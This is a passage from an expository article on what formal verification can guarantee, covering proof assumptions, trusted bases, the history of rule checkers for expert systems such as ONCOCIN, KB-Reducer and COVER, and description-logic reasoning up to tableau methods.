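# What formal verification can guarantee for knowledge-based systems, and how far the guarantees extend to learned models

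## What a formal guarantee is

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer system has or lacks a stated property. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Turing proved a lemma about each instruction, then combined the lemmas into a proof about the whole program. Industry adopted the method later. According to *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on medical-device software, engineers proved the logic of the software that runs the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro before they wrote the code.

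Researchers have tried to prove properties of two kinds of AI program. A knowledge-based system answers questions, or acts, by reasoning over a *knowledge base*, which is a set of facts and rules in a formal language. A *learned model*, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from parameters fitted to data. The first checker for the rules of an expert system appeared in 1982, and the first proofs about neural networks came almost thirty years later. Researchers can prove quite different things about the two, but the results always have the same form.

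### The form of a guarantee

A formal guarantee means that a property P holds in every case allowed by a system description D and a set of assumptions A. The formal statement of P is the *specification*.

For a program, A is often a condition on the input (the precondition) and P a condition on the output (the postcondition). In a toy example from Albarghouthi, a program adds 1 to its input x, the precondition is that x is at most 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The property fails because x = 0.1 gives 1.1. An input that breaks a specification is called a *counterexample*. With the tighter precondition that x is at most 0, one line of arithmetic proves the property for infinitely many inputs at once. The proof does not cover x = 5, which the precondition excludes.

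A tester, by contrast, runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs, so a clean result covers only those inputs. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that proofs make "for all" claims and tests make "there exists" claims. This gives tests one advantage, since a single failing input proves that a bug exists and anyone can run it again.

A proof can cover far more cases than testing can. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression library, together with proofs in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker. One theorem guarantees that compressing any input smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. The number of such inputs has more than two billion digits. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an automated attack on the same library that ran 105,823,818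 tests in about 19 hours, which covers only a tiny fraction of the cases. Rare faults can survive for years in the untested cases. As the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reported in *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a verification project by Anthropic and the firm Theorem found a fault in an image decoder that takes an input of almost 64 MB, and over 2 GB of memory, to trigger.

### Entailment and consistency

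For a knowledge base, the cases are possible situations. *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece's survey of early rule checkers, uses small examples about a university. A knowledge base of this kind might contain two rules: every professor has a doctorate, and everyone with a doctorate is a graduate. There are eight possible combinations of whether a person is a professor, has a doctorate and is a graduate. The rules exclude four of them, and none of the remaining four includes a professor who is not a graduate. The rules therefore *entail* that every professor is a graduate, meaning that this statement is true in every situation in which the knowledge base is true. They do not entail that every graduate is a professor, because one of the remaining combinations is a graduate who has no doctorate and is not a professor.

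A knowledge base is *consistent* if at least one possible situation makes all of it true. In another of Preece's examples, the rules are that teaching assistants are staff, that teaching assistants enrolled on a course are students, and that nobody is both staff and student. These rules are consistent, because a university with no enrolled teaching assistants satisfies them all. With the added fact that Ann is an enrolled teaching assistant, no possible situation makes the whole knowledge base true.

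An inconsistent knowledge base is true in no situation, so there is no situation in which it is true and some other statement is false. It therefore entails every statement and its negation, including statements that have nothing to do with Ann.

### Soundness, completeness and decidability

A *reasoner* is a program that computes entailments and tests consistency. Like any verification tool, it is *sound* if its positive answers are always correct, and *complete* if it finds every correct positive answer, given enough time. Suppose the rules are that every professor has a doctorate and everyone with a doctorate is a graduate. Given "Ann is a professor", a reasoner that applies one rule and then stops derives that Ann has a doctorate, but not that she is a graduate. Both conclusions follow from the rules, so this reasoner is sound but incomplete. A reasoner that applied the rules backwards,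 from "graduate" to "professor", would be unsound.

A question is *decidable* if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. Listing the combinations, as in the professor example, decides entailment for any knowledge base built from a finite number of yes-or-no statements. A decidable question can still take too long to answer this way, since 300 such statements have more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. The best-known undecidable question is whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

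Tool builders often give up completeness to gain speed. For example, a tool might track only the range in which each number lies. If x lies between 0 and 1, the tool computes x − x by subtracting one range from the other and gets a range from −1 to 1, although the true answer is always 0. If a user checks whether the result stays below 0.5, the tool returns "unknown", even though the property holds. That result is unhelpful but not false, and when the tool returns "proved", the property does hold. Albarghouthi's textbook divides methods for verifying neural networks into complete methods and faster approximate ones.

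An unsound tool can report "proved" for a false property, and the user cannot tell that result from a correct one. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 28 July describe a bug in the kernel, the small core program that makes the final check on whether a proof is valid. A malicious program could get the kernel to accept a proof of "false", and with it any other theorem, for the same reason that an inconsistent knowledge base entails everything. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, quotes the developers' account that three days earlier Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of the bug. The developers issued a fix within an hour of the report. An honest author would have been unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, but acceptance by that kernel alone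 was no longer evidence that a proof from an untrusted source was valid.

### Three questions to ask of any proof

Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) sorts failures of verified software into invalid proofs, wrong properties and wrong assumptions. These categories correspond closely to the questions of whether the proof is correct, whether the specification is the right one, and whether the formal description matches the world. Most failures do not involve the kernel of a proof checker.

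**Is the proof correct?** According to Computer Things, bugs in proof checkers are far rarer than any other cause of trouble. A more common danger is the command in most proof checkers that accepts a statement without proof so that the author can prove it later. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports a case from libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library. One lemma falsely states that certain 12-bit values, which range from 0 to 4095, fit into a single bit. It remained in the library because the default build settings skip the slow proofs, even though the documentation listed the module as verified.

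Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, but not whether the specification is the right one. Validation, as defined in the glossary of *Software is infrastructure* (2025), checks whether the product fulfils its intended purpose. (Preece uses "validation" more broadly, for both.) Computer Things gives the example of a function named `inc`, for "increment", whose only specification is that it turns whole numbers into whole numbers. A version that subtracts 1 would meet that specification.

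Specifications can also contain plain mistakes. Symbolic Software found one in libcrux's formal statement of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. One step divides by 2^d, where d is the number of bits in the compressed value, and should round to the nearest whole number by first adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1). The specification instead adds 1664, the right constant for a neighbouring function that divides by 3329. With d = 1, the specification turns an input of 0 into 832 instead of 0. The running code was correct. An attempt to complete the proof would have failed and exposed the mismatch, but the build settings accepted this proof unchecked too.

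Symbolic Software was in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can redo the arithmetic. On the same day, Bhargavan (2026) gave Cryspen's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Bhargavan also reported that, over nine years of experience with an older library, HACL*, its developers had twice found errors in their specifications, while users more often found faults in the small unverified parts. The two accounts can be reconciled, because wrong specifications are uncommon but do happen.

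In pure mathematics, checking the statement and the proof is enough, because there is no further question about whether objects such as prime numbers behave as described. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in 17 million lines of Lean, and that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof separately. They ran several independent checkers on the proof.

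A formal guarantee about anything that runs on a physical machine always depends on whether the formal description matches the world. seL4, a small operating-system core, has some of the strongest proofs in existence. One of its theorems is that secrets do not leak between programs, assuming the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that this assumption is false because the model leaves out timing. The theorem is still valid, but it doesn't cover an attacker who infers secrets by measuring how long operations take.

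### The trusted base

A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for its guarantee to hold: the specification, the model of the system, the proof checker, and everything below the level the proof covers. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), a study of tools for cryptographic software, argues that every verification result depends on a trusted base. Even CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, needed a careful account of the unverified code around it.

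The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were all correct. Later work removed the compiler assumption on some processors by proving that the compiled program matches the source. The proof still assumes that the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. People review the unproved code by hand.

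The attack on lean-zip shows that faults can remain outside the verified code even when the proofs are good. The 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ support code on which every Lean program depends. When a program requests a block of nearly 2^64 bytes, a sum overflows and the runtime reserves about 23 bytes instead. The runs also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, for which nobody had written any theorems.

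One remedy is to prove things about the compiled machine code directly, which removes the compiler and the meaning of the programming language from the trusted base. Anthropic and Theorem used this approach to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash under stated conditions. РБК-Україна notes that the proofs apply to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a modelled Linux environment. Keles welcomes the approach but calls the remaining trusted base "huge".

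Keles concludes that people should call only particular properties of software "formally verified", not the software itself. Calling the software verified did little harm with CompCert or seL4, which reviewers had examined closely and other researchers had built upon. By Keles's rough guess, AI has since multiplied the volume of "verified" software a thousandfold, and most of it has not had that scrutiny or use. The word also covers very different achievements. *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods* lists proofs of some properties of a program, proofs about part of a program, and proofs about a model that somebody must still turn into a program. All of these can be useful. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, proposes judging a verification claim by how strong the property is and how closely the model matches reality.

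### Knowledge bases and learned models

Each statement in a knowledge base has a stated meaning. The term "professor" refers to professors, so a university registrar can read the rule that every professor has a doctorate and point out that two professors don't have one. People can check in this way whether each rule is true of the world, although the work may be tedious.

A neural network is just as exact a mathematical object. Albarghouthi defines it as a graph of simple operations. In the smallest example, one node doubles its input and adds 1, and the next replaces negative numbers with 0, which gives the function f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). Large networks have a vast number of such parts, but anyone who has the parameters can write down the whole function, and the program computes that function, apart from rounding errors. However, the parts have no stated meaning. The 2 in the formula does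 not stand for anything, so an expert cannot judge it true or false.

Writing the specification is harder still. Turing could compare a factorial program with the definition of a factorial, but "recognise cats" has no mathematical definition, and developers train networks for such tasks because they cannot write one. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods*, Wayne makes the same point about telling parks from birds, a distinction that pictures can illustrate but not define. Albarghouthi argues that specifying is harder than verifying.

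Researchers have therefore settled for narrower properties that they can state exactly. The most studied is *local robustness*. For example, a specification might require a network to give the same label to an original image and to every version of it in which no pixel differs by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network labels an image of a cat as a dog, a proof of local robustness guarantees that it will give all those versions the same wrong label.

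## 1982 to the mid-1990s: checking the rules of expert systems

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field, such as cancer treatment or telephone repair, where people would otherwise consult a specialist. Many expert systems of the 1980s were knowledge-based systems with two separate parts: a knowledge base of if-then rules, and a general program, the *inference engine*, that applies the rules to the case at hand. Each rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion. Three crude rules for diagnosing measles will serve as an example:

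- R1: fever and rash imply measles.
- R2: fever implies measles.
- R3: vaccinated implies not measles.

A forward-chaining engine starts with the facts about a patient, adds the conclusion of any rule whose conditions hold, and repeats this until no rule adds anything new. A backward-chaining engine starts with a question, such as whether the patient has measles. It finds the rules whose conclusions could answer it and tries to establish their conditions by applying other rules or asking the user.

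Developers often took the inference engine ready-made, so Morell (1989), in *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, considered the knowledge base the crucial part to verify. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described how mistakes could enter it. An expert's knowledge might have gaps, an engineer new to the field might misunderstand an expert new to computers, or someone might mistype a rule. Such mistakes could have serious consequences in a system like GIBUS, an expert system for the European Space Agency that advised operators on the care of satellite batteries. According to Preece, Talbot and Vignollet (1997), in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, a battery that discharges too far can produce hydrogen and destroy the satellite.

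At first, builders ran their systems on sample cases and checked the answers. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe thought that even hundreds of test runs could rarely guarantee a knowledge base free of errors. A new system often could not run any cases until its developers had encoded most of the rules. The three researchers therefore wrote a program that examined the rules directly, without test data or a working inference engine.

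### The ONCOCIN checker

Their program checked the rules of ONCOCIN, which advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. One rule sets a drug dose to 75% of the previous dose if the patient is starting the first treatment cycle after an aborted one and the blood counts do not call for a reduction.

The checker sorts the rules into groups that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination. For each group, it collects all the conditions in the rules, lists every combination of their values, and works out which rules apply to each combination. In an example from Suwa and colleagues, the group that sets the dose of the drug cytoxan has three conditions with two values each, which gives eight combinations.

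| Blood counts call for a lower dose | Treatment cycle | First cycle after major radiation | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | first | yes | 80 | none |
| yes | first | yes | 67 and 667 | redundancy |
| no | first | no | 76 (default) | none |
| yes | first | no | no rule | missing rule |
| no | later | yes | 82 | none |
| yes | later | yes | 69 and 600 | conflict |
| no | later | no | 76 (default) | none |
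| yes | later | no | no rule | missing rule |

Rules 67 and 667 give the same dose, but rules 69 and 600 give different doses because only rule 69 reduces the dose for low blood counts. ONCOCIN stops trying rules once it has a dose, so the patient's dose would depend on whether it tried rule 69 or rule 600 first. All four findings concern patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose.

Suwa and colleagues ran the checker regularly while building ONCOCIN. It found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context. Once, the checker proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of values, and while discussing it the team realised that several yes-or-no variables were really different values of a single variable.

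*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins, Laffey and colleagues, 1985) described Lockheed's CHECK program, which added further checks, including one for circular chains of rules. CHECK compares every pair of rules, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n rules. In the measles rules, it would find that R1 is superfluous, because R1 has the same conclusion as R2 and all of R2's conditions plus one more. But it would miss the clash between R2 and R3, because it compares the conditions of two rules before it reports a conflict, and "fever" and "vaccinated" are different conditions.

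### Four kinds of anomaly

Early developers used words such as "redundant" and "conflicting" in different senses, which made their tools hard to compare. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, replaced them with definitions in logic. Let K be a set of rules. An *environment* E is a set of inputs that a user might supply, and E is *permissible* unless it contains a combination that the domain experts have declared impossible, such as "male" and "pregnant". Write C(K, E) for the final conclusions that follow from K and E together. There are then four kinds of anomaly:

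- *Redundancy*: K contains a rule r such that C(K, E) stays the same for every permissible E when r is removed.
- *Ambivalence*, or conflict: for some permissible E, the rules lead to a statement and its negation, or to another combination that the experts have declared impossible.
- *Circularity*: a chain of rules leads from a conclusion back to itself.
- *Deficiency*: for some permissible E, C(K, E) is empty.

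The measles rules have three yes-or-no inputs (fever, rash and vaccination), so there are eight kinds of patient. R1 is redundant because R2 already diagnoses measles in every patient with a fever, with or without a rash. The rules are ambivalent for the two kinds of patient who have a fever and are vaccinated, and deficient for the two kinds who have no fever and are not vaccinated. The other four kinds get exactly one answer. There is no circularity, but a fourth rule, "measles implies rash", would create it. A backward-chaining engine using R1 to establish measles would then need to establish the rash, which would require establishing measles.

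Like the earlier rules about teaching assistants, the three measles rules are consistent by themselves. Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, call this consistency temporary, because it lasts only until the system receives a certain fact. A checker that tested the rules alone would find nothing wrong, so a checker also has to search the permissible inputs. The result therefore depends on both the rules and the experts' declarations. If a clinic treated only unvaccinated patients, the experts could declare "vaccinated" an impossible input, and the contradiction between R2 and R3 would disappear.

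### Searching all the inputs

With n inputs that can each take v values, there are vⁿ combinations. Preece and colleagues describe a knowledge base of 162 rules with 16 six-valued inputs, which has about 2.8 trillion combinations. Another, with 144 rules and 49 three-valued inputs, has about 2.4 × 10²³. Dividing ONCOCIN's rules by context kept its tables small, but not every knowledge base divides into small parts. In two that Preece and colleagues worked with, over 90% of the rules set a single quantity.

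*Knowledge-Base Reduction* (Ginsberg, 1988) describes a way to work from the rules instead of listing the combinations. Its program, KB-Reducer, computes a *label* for each conclusion, made up of the minimal sets of inputs that lead to it. For "measles", R1 contributes the set {fever, rash} and R2 contributes {fever}. The program drops the larger set because {fever} is enough by itself. The label for "not measles" is {vaccinated}. KB-Reducer then combines the two labels into {fever, vaccinated}, finds that nobody has declared this combination impossible, and reports a potential contradiction. It also reports R1 as redundant, because R1's only set was dropped from the label.

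Labels also work through chains of rules. Suppose two rules replace R3, "vaccinated implies immune" and "immune implies not measles". The label for "immune" is {vaccinated}, so the label for "not measles" is still {vaccinated}, and the program finds the same contradiction.

For rules without variables, the method can in principle find every contradiction and every redundancy, so it is complete in the sense used for reasoners. Ginsberg acknowledged that any method with that guarantee must be impractically slow in the worst case. Each input may appear in an environment as true, as false or not at all, so n inputs allow up to 3ⁿ environments. KB-Reducer took ten hours to generate 35,000 environments for a knowledge base of 570 rules. Ginsberg argued that the worst case would rarely occur, since somebody would have to write rules that distinguish between nearly all the combinations.

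KB-Reducer's original test for redundant rules was faulty because its results depended on the order in which the program computed the labels. Ginsberg later published a corrected procedure. KB-Reducer's results also rest on assumptions about the inference engine, for example that new facts never cancel earlier conclusions.

COVER, a tool from Concordia University in Montreal, searched for missing rules, which KB-Reducer did not do. It combined only inputs that existing rules already connected, and it tried small combinations first. If it found that no rule covered "does not teach", it did not need to try longer combinations that included it. COVER generated about 168,000 environments for the knowledge base with 2.8 trillion combinations, and about 11,000 for the one with 2.4 × 10²³. The search was incomplete, because COVER could overlook a missing rule that needed two inputs the designers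 had never connected in any rule.

### Results on five systems

Preece and Shinghal (1994), in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, ran COVER on five expert systems. Two were demonstrations: a NASA system that diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a jet-propelled backpack for astronauts, and a university system for neurological diagnosis. The other three were in regular use at 3M for selecting products, in the British health service for planning care, and at Bell Canada for diagnosing faults. The developers had tested all five to their satisfaction and delivered them, but COVER still found anomalies, sometimes in surprisingly large numbers, and many were real errors.

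In the NASA system, one rule applied only when the backpack's automatic attitude hold was off and its gyro was on. These conditions cannot occur together, so the rule could never fire and the system could not use it to report the failure it described. The rule should have required attitude hold to be on. Rushby and Crow (1990) also found errors in the system. A Lockheed report, *Validation of Knowledge Based Systems* (1991), describes a check of its 104 rules that found four redundant rules, nine unreachable predicates (properties or relations that the rules name) and many rules that could never fire.

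The health service's system contained a subtler error. One rule set "going home" to "no" for homeless patients. Another set every category of home assessment, including "going home", to "irrelevant" for the same patients. Neither rule looks wrong by itself, but together they gave "going home" two values when it could have only one.

Preece and Shinghal also identified three common sources of false alarms. Some designers had deliberately written a general rule as a fallback for a more specific one, some had created loops intentionally, and some had left out rules for cases where the system should do nothing. COVER reported one such gap in Bell Canada's system, where a fuse had not blown but the user had replaced it anyway.

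The fastest checks proved the most useful. They look for conditions that nothing can satisfy, conclusions that nothing uses and inputs that no rule mentions, and their running time grows in proportion to the number of rules. The exhaustive search through chains of rules takes far more computation. If each rule has b conditions and each chain has d rules, the number of paths grows roughly as bᵈ. With three conditions per rule, the number of paths rises from nine for chains of two rules to 59,049 for chains of ten. Most real chains were short, and the search took minutes or less on four of the five systems but hours on Bell Canada's. Preece and Shinghal cautioned that the five systems were not a representative sample.

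### Anomalies and errors

An anomaly is only a sign of a possible error, and a rule base without anomalies can still contain false rules. Deleting R1 would remove the redundancy but leave R2, under which every unvaccinated patient with a fever has measles. The mistake is probably a condition missing from R2. A knowledge base containing only the two rules "fever implies measles" and "no fever implies not measles" has no redundancy, conflict, loop or gap, but it diagnoses measles in every influenza patient with a fever.

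Morell made a similar point with a knowledge base about football players in which Joe is both male and pregnant. A program cannot detect a problem from these symbols alone, so somebody has to supply the constraint that no man is pregnant. Even then, the program cannot determine which entry is wrong, since "Joe" might be short for Josephine.

Defenders of the checks replied that the checks find errors that tests are likely to miss, and the errors in delivered systems support this. The evidence from controlled experiments is more mixed. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet describe an experiment at the University of Minnesota in which researchers planted faults in a 41-rule system. Manual testing found most of them, while a consistency checker did poorly. But the system was small enough to test exhaustively, and the checker compared only pairs of rules. In their own experiment, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet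 planted about 25 faults in each of three copies of GIBUS, which has 207 rules, and tried a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a testing tool. Each tool found faults that the others missed, which is a good reason to use checks and tests together.

Boeing analysed seven of its systems with a later version of KB-Reducer and found a variety of faults, but rule-checking tools never came into widespread use. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet blamed this partly on a lack of evidence that the tools worked. In *Building the Right System Right*, Preece called the state of knowledge on the subject "very restricted and sparse".

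### Three levels of rigour

Checking for anomalies is the least demanding of three levels of verification. It needs no specification for the particular system, because redundancy or conflict is suspicious in any rule base.

A more demanding aim is to prove *safety properties*, which state what a system must always or never do. For example, a property of a system that advises on drugs might be that it never recommends more than a fixed maximum dose. Preece reports John Rushby's argument that developers can often state such minimum requirements precisely even when they cannot define the best answer. A proof would then rule out particular disasters without showing that the advice was good. Lockheed's EVA tool included a checker that tried to prove that a knowledge base could never violate stated constraints.

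A system is fully correct if it gives the right answer for every permissible input. Proving this requires a specification of the right answers. Morell observed that such specifications were often missing, and that developers defended this by arguing that a specification would take more work than the rules. Morell also noted that a complete description of the field could itself serve as the knowledge base, given a suitable engine. The rules were meant to capture expertise that nobody had managed to define in any other way, so full correctness usually could not be proved.

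Some researchers treated a rule base as a program that changes its stored facts step by step, and tried to prove that it could never reach a forbidden state. According to Preece, most of these attempts dealt with toy problems such as noughts and crosses or packing groceries, and even those took a great deal of effort.

### Rules without a defined meaning

All these definitions treat a rule as a statement in logic, but many rule languages worked differently. In a typical one, the engine kept its current facts in a *working memory*. A rule with a positive conclusion added a fact, and a rule with a negative conclusion deleted one. Suppose a vaccinated patient has a fever. If R2 fires first, it adds "measles" and R3 then deletes it. If R3 fires first, there is nothing to delete, and R2 then adds "measles", which stays. The two rules contradict each other in logic, but the running system gives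 a single answer that depends on the firing order.

Some designers relied on such effects. Bell Canada's system contained two rules with different repair instructions, one of which had all the conditions of the other plus one more. The rules worked correctly because the engine tried them in file order and the designer had put the more specific one first. Nothing in the rules recorded this dependence on order, so COVER reported an anomaly. The designer could have removed the dependence by adding a condition, but the team left the rules alone because the change would have made them more complicated.

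Other systems attached numerical weights to their conclusions, so a redundant rule could make them count the same evidence twice and overstate the certainty of a diagnosis. Preece and colleagues excluded these systems from their definitions because the weights had no clear meaning in logic.

A proof about rules interpreted as logic therefore applies to the running system only if the engine interprets them the same way. Zhang and Luqi cited an earlier judgement that giving the existing rule languages an exact meaning was "a hopeless task", and offered an approximate meaning instead. They argued that the need for verification should eventually lead to languages designed with a manageable meaning from the start. Other researchers were already developing such languages, called description logics, in which a reasoner can decide whether a knowledge base is consistent.

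## 1984 to today: description logics and reasoners that decide consistency

Description logics grew out of *semantic networks*, diagrams from the 1960s and 1970s that showed kinds of things as nodes and relationships as links. A link from "mother" to "parent", for instance, meant that all mothers are parents. According to *The Description Logic Handbook*, by Baader, McGuinness and colleagues, the diagrams had no precise meaning, and two systems could behave differently even when their parts looked the same and had the same names. By the late 1970s researchers had found that first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", could define their meaning precisely. Most networks needed only a small part of that logic, so a specialised reasoner could be used instead of a general theorem prover.

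### Concepts, roles, axioms and facts

A *concept* stands for a set of individuals, such as all doctors. A *role* stands for a relationship between two individuals, such as hasChild. Operators build larger concepts out of smaller ones. The basic description logic ALC has five:

| Notation | Members | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C ⊓ D | everything in both C and D | Person ⊓ Female |
| C ⊔ D | everything in C or D or both | Doctor ⊔ Lawyer |
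| ¬C | everything outside C | ¬Doctor |
| ∃R.C | everything that R links to at least one member of C | ∃hasChild.Doctor |
| ∀R.C | everything that R links only to members of C | ∀hasChild.Doctor |

The last example includes people without children, because none of their children is an exception.

A knowledge base has two parts. The *TBox* (T for "terminology") contains general axioms. The axiom C ⊑ D means every member of C is a member of D, and C ≡ D means C and D have the same members. The *ABox* (A for "assertions") contains facts about named individuals, such as hasChild(anna, jacopo). If the TBox defines Woman ≡ Person ⊓ Female and the ABox lists Anna as a female person, the knowledge base entails that Anna is a woman.

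In a description logic, a possible situation consists of a non-empty set of individuals, a subset of those individuals for each concept name, a set of pairs of individuals for each role name, and one individual for each personal name. The axiom C ⊑ D is true in a situation if the set for C is a subset of the set for D. Consistency and entailment have the same definitions as before.

People who build a knowledge base usually ask two more questions. The first is whether a concept is *satisfiable*, meaning that it has a member in at least one situation that makes the knowledge base true. The second is whether a concept D *subsumes* a concept C, meaning that C ⊑ D is true in all such situations. A reasoner that works out every subsumption between the named concepts can arrange them in a hierarchy, which is called *classification*.

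A single test for consistency can answer all these questions. To check whether C ⊑ D follows, the reasoner adds a new individual that belongs to C and not to D. If the knowledge base becomes inconsistent, no such individual can exist, so C ⊑ D follows. To check whether Anna must be a grandmother, the reasoner assumes she is not one and runs the same test.

### The cost of one more operator

Each new operator makes a description language more expressive, but it can also make reasoning harder. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, Brachman and Levesque (1984) showed that adding a single operator can make reasoning much harder. Their smaller language, FL⁻, could express "and", "all children are doctors" and "has at least one child". The larger language, FL, added an operator that restricts a role to certain individuals, turning "child" into "son" or "rich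 child".

Brachman and Levesque gave a simple algorithm for testing whether a description A subsumes a description B in FL⁻. It splits both descriptions into components, merges the restrictions on each role, and looks in B for a match to every component of A. If A contains "all children are X", the algorithm looks in B for "all children are Y" and then tests whether X subsumes Y. They proved that the algorithm is sound and complete. To prove completeness, for each way a match can fail, they constructed a situation in which something belongs to B but not to A. The running time grows with the square of the length of the descriptions.

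The same comparison fails in FL. Consider people whose children are all rich and whose rich children are all doctors. All their children must be doctors, but neither component implies this alone. An algorithm for FL must therefore combine components, and these combinations can be as complicated as any puzzle in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Brachman and Levesque proved this by translating such puzzles into FL. Subsumption in FL is *co-NP-complete*, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists strongly believe have no fast solution.

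They called this jump a "computational cliff", and its location was hard to predict by intuition. The smaller language remained tractable even with two added operators that look more powerful, one for "at least n" and one for chains of roles such as "child of a child".

### From KL-ONE to OWL

KL-ONE, a system that Ronald Brachman and colleagues developed in the late 1970s, introduced most of the ideas behind description logics. *Subsumption in KL-ONE is Undecidable* (Schmidt-Schauß, 1988) proved that no algorithm can always decide whether one KL-ONE concept subsumes another. The proof uses only FL's four operators and *role value maps*, which require two chains of roles to lead to the same individuals. A role value map can define, for example, the concept of people whose children's doctors are the same as their own. *Decidable Reasoning in Terminological KR Systems* lists similar results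 for two other systems, NIKL and U.

Early reasoners in this family treated two concepts as diagrams and checked whether one diagram fitted inside the other. They were sound but incomplete, so some of their negative answers were wrong. After 1988 it was clear that no program could avoid every wrong answer for the full KL-ONE language.

Designers made different trade-offs between expressiveness, completeness and speed. AT&T's CLASSIC had a small language so that reasoning could be complete and fast. LOOM and BACK had rich languages, but their reasoners missed some conclusions. KRIS combined a fairly rich language with complete reasoning, but it was slower.

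*Attributive concept descriptions with complements* (1991) introduced ALC and the approach behind KRIS. Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka allowed "or" and "not" on any concept, left out role value maps, and proved that subsumption was decidable. Other researchers then added operators while checking that each new language stayed decidable. In 1998, the FaCT reasoner showed that heavy optimisation could make complete reasoning practical for expressive logics.

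This research supplied the logical basis for OWL, the Web Ontology Language ("ontology" is the field's usual word for a knowledge base). OWL 2, the second version of the standard, is based on an expressive description logic called SROIQ(D), as Peñaloza notes in *Explaining Axiom Pinpointing*.

### The tableau method

Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka's algorithm was the first *tableau* method for description logics. A tableau reasoner tries to construct a situation in which the whole knowledge base is true, and either succeeds or reaches a contradiction on every path.

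Take a TBox with three axioms. The reasoner turns each axiom C ⊑ D into a requirement that every individual must be outside C or inside D:

| Axiom | Requirement on every individual |
|---|---|
| Penguin ⊑ Bird | it is not a penguin, or it is a bird |
| Bird ⊑ Flies | it is not a bird, or it flies |
| Penguin ⊑ ¬Flies | it is not a penguin, or it does not fly |

With no facts, the reasoner starts with an arbitrary individual x. It can make x neither a penguin nor a bird, which meets all three requirements. The knowledge base is therefore consistent.

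The reasoner can also test whether the concept Penguin is satisfiable, by starting with an x that is a penguin:

1. By the first requirement, x is not a penguin or x is a bird. The first option contradicts the starting point, so x is a bird.
2. By the second requirement, x is not a bird or x flies. The first option contradicts step 1, so x flies.
3. By the third requirement, x is not a penguin or x does not fly. Both options contradict something already established.

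A contradiction in which an individual is both inside and outside a concept is called a *clash*. Every path ends in a clash, so there are no penguins in any situation that makes the axioms true. The knowledge base is consistent only because it contains no penguins. If someone adds the fact Penguin(tux), the same steps lead to a clash for Tux, and the whole knowledge base becomes inconsistent.

The measles rules in the previous section had the same weakness, since they were consistent until a vaccinated patient had a fever. Here the satisfiability test finds the conflict before anyone enters a penguin. But the test finds a conflict only when a concept it checks cannot have any members. If the measles rules are written as the axioms "everyone with a fever has measles" and "nobody vaccinated has measles", the concepts "person with a fever" and "vaccinated person" can each still have members,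 so both pass. The reasoner would derive that no vaccinated person ever has a fever, and somebody would have to notice that this is absurd.

An author might repair the penguin example by changing the second axiom to Bird ⊑ ¬Flies, "no bird flies". Tux can then be a penguin, a bird and flightless without contradiction, so the reasoner correctly reports that the knowledge base is consistent, although the new axiom is false of almost every bird. "Every bird that is not a penguin flies" is a better repair and also consistent, but it is false of ostriches. The consistency test gives both repairs the same result as it would give a true description of birds.

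### Inventing individuals and stopping

Roles require more work, because the reasoner may have to create individuals. Suppose the question is whether everyone with a child who is a doctor and a child who is a lawyer has a child who is both. The reasoner assumes a parent for whom this is false. It creates one child who is a doctor and another who is a lawyer, and requires each child to lack at least one of the two professions. The doctor is then not a lawyer, and the lawyer is not a doctor. There is no clash, so the conclusion does not follow, and this family is a counterexample. If the parent can have at most one child, the reasoner must merge the two children. The merged child is both a doctor and a lawyer but is still required to lack one of the professions. Either choice produces a clash, so the conclusion follows.

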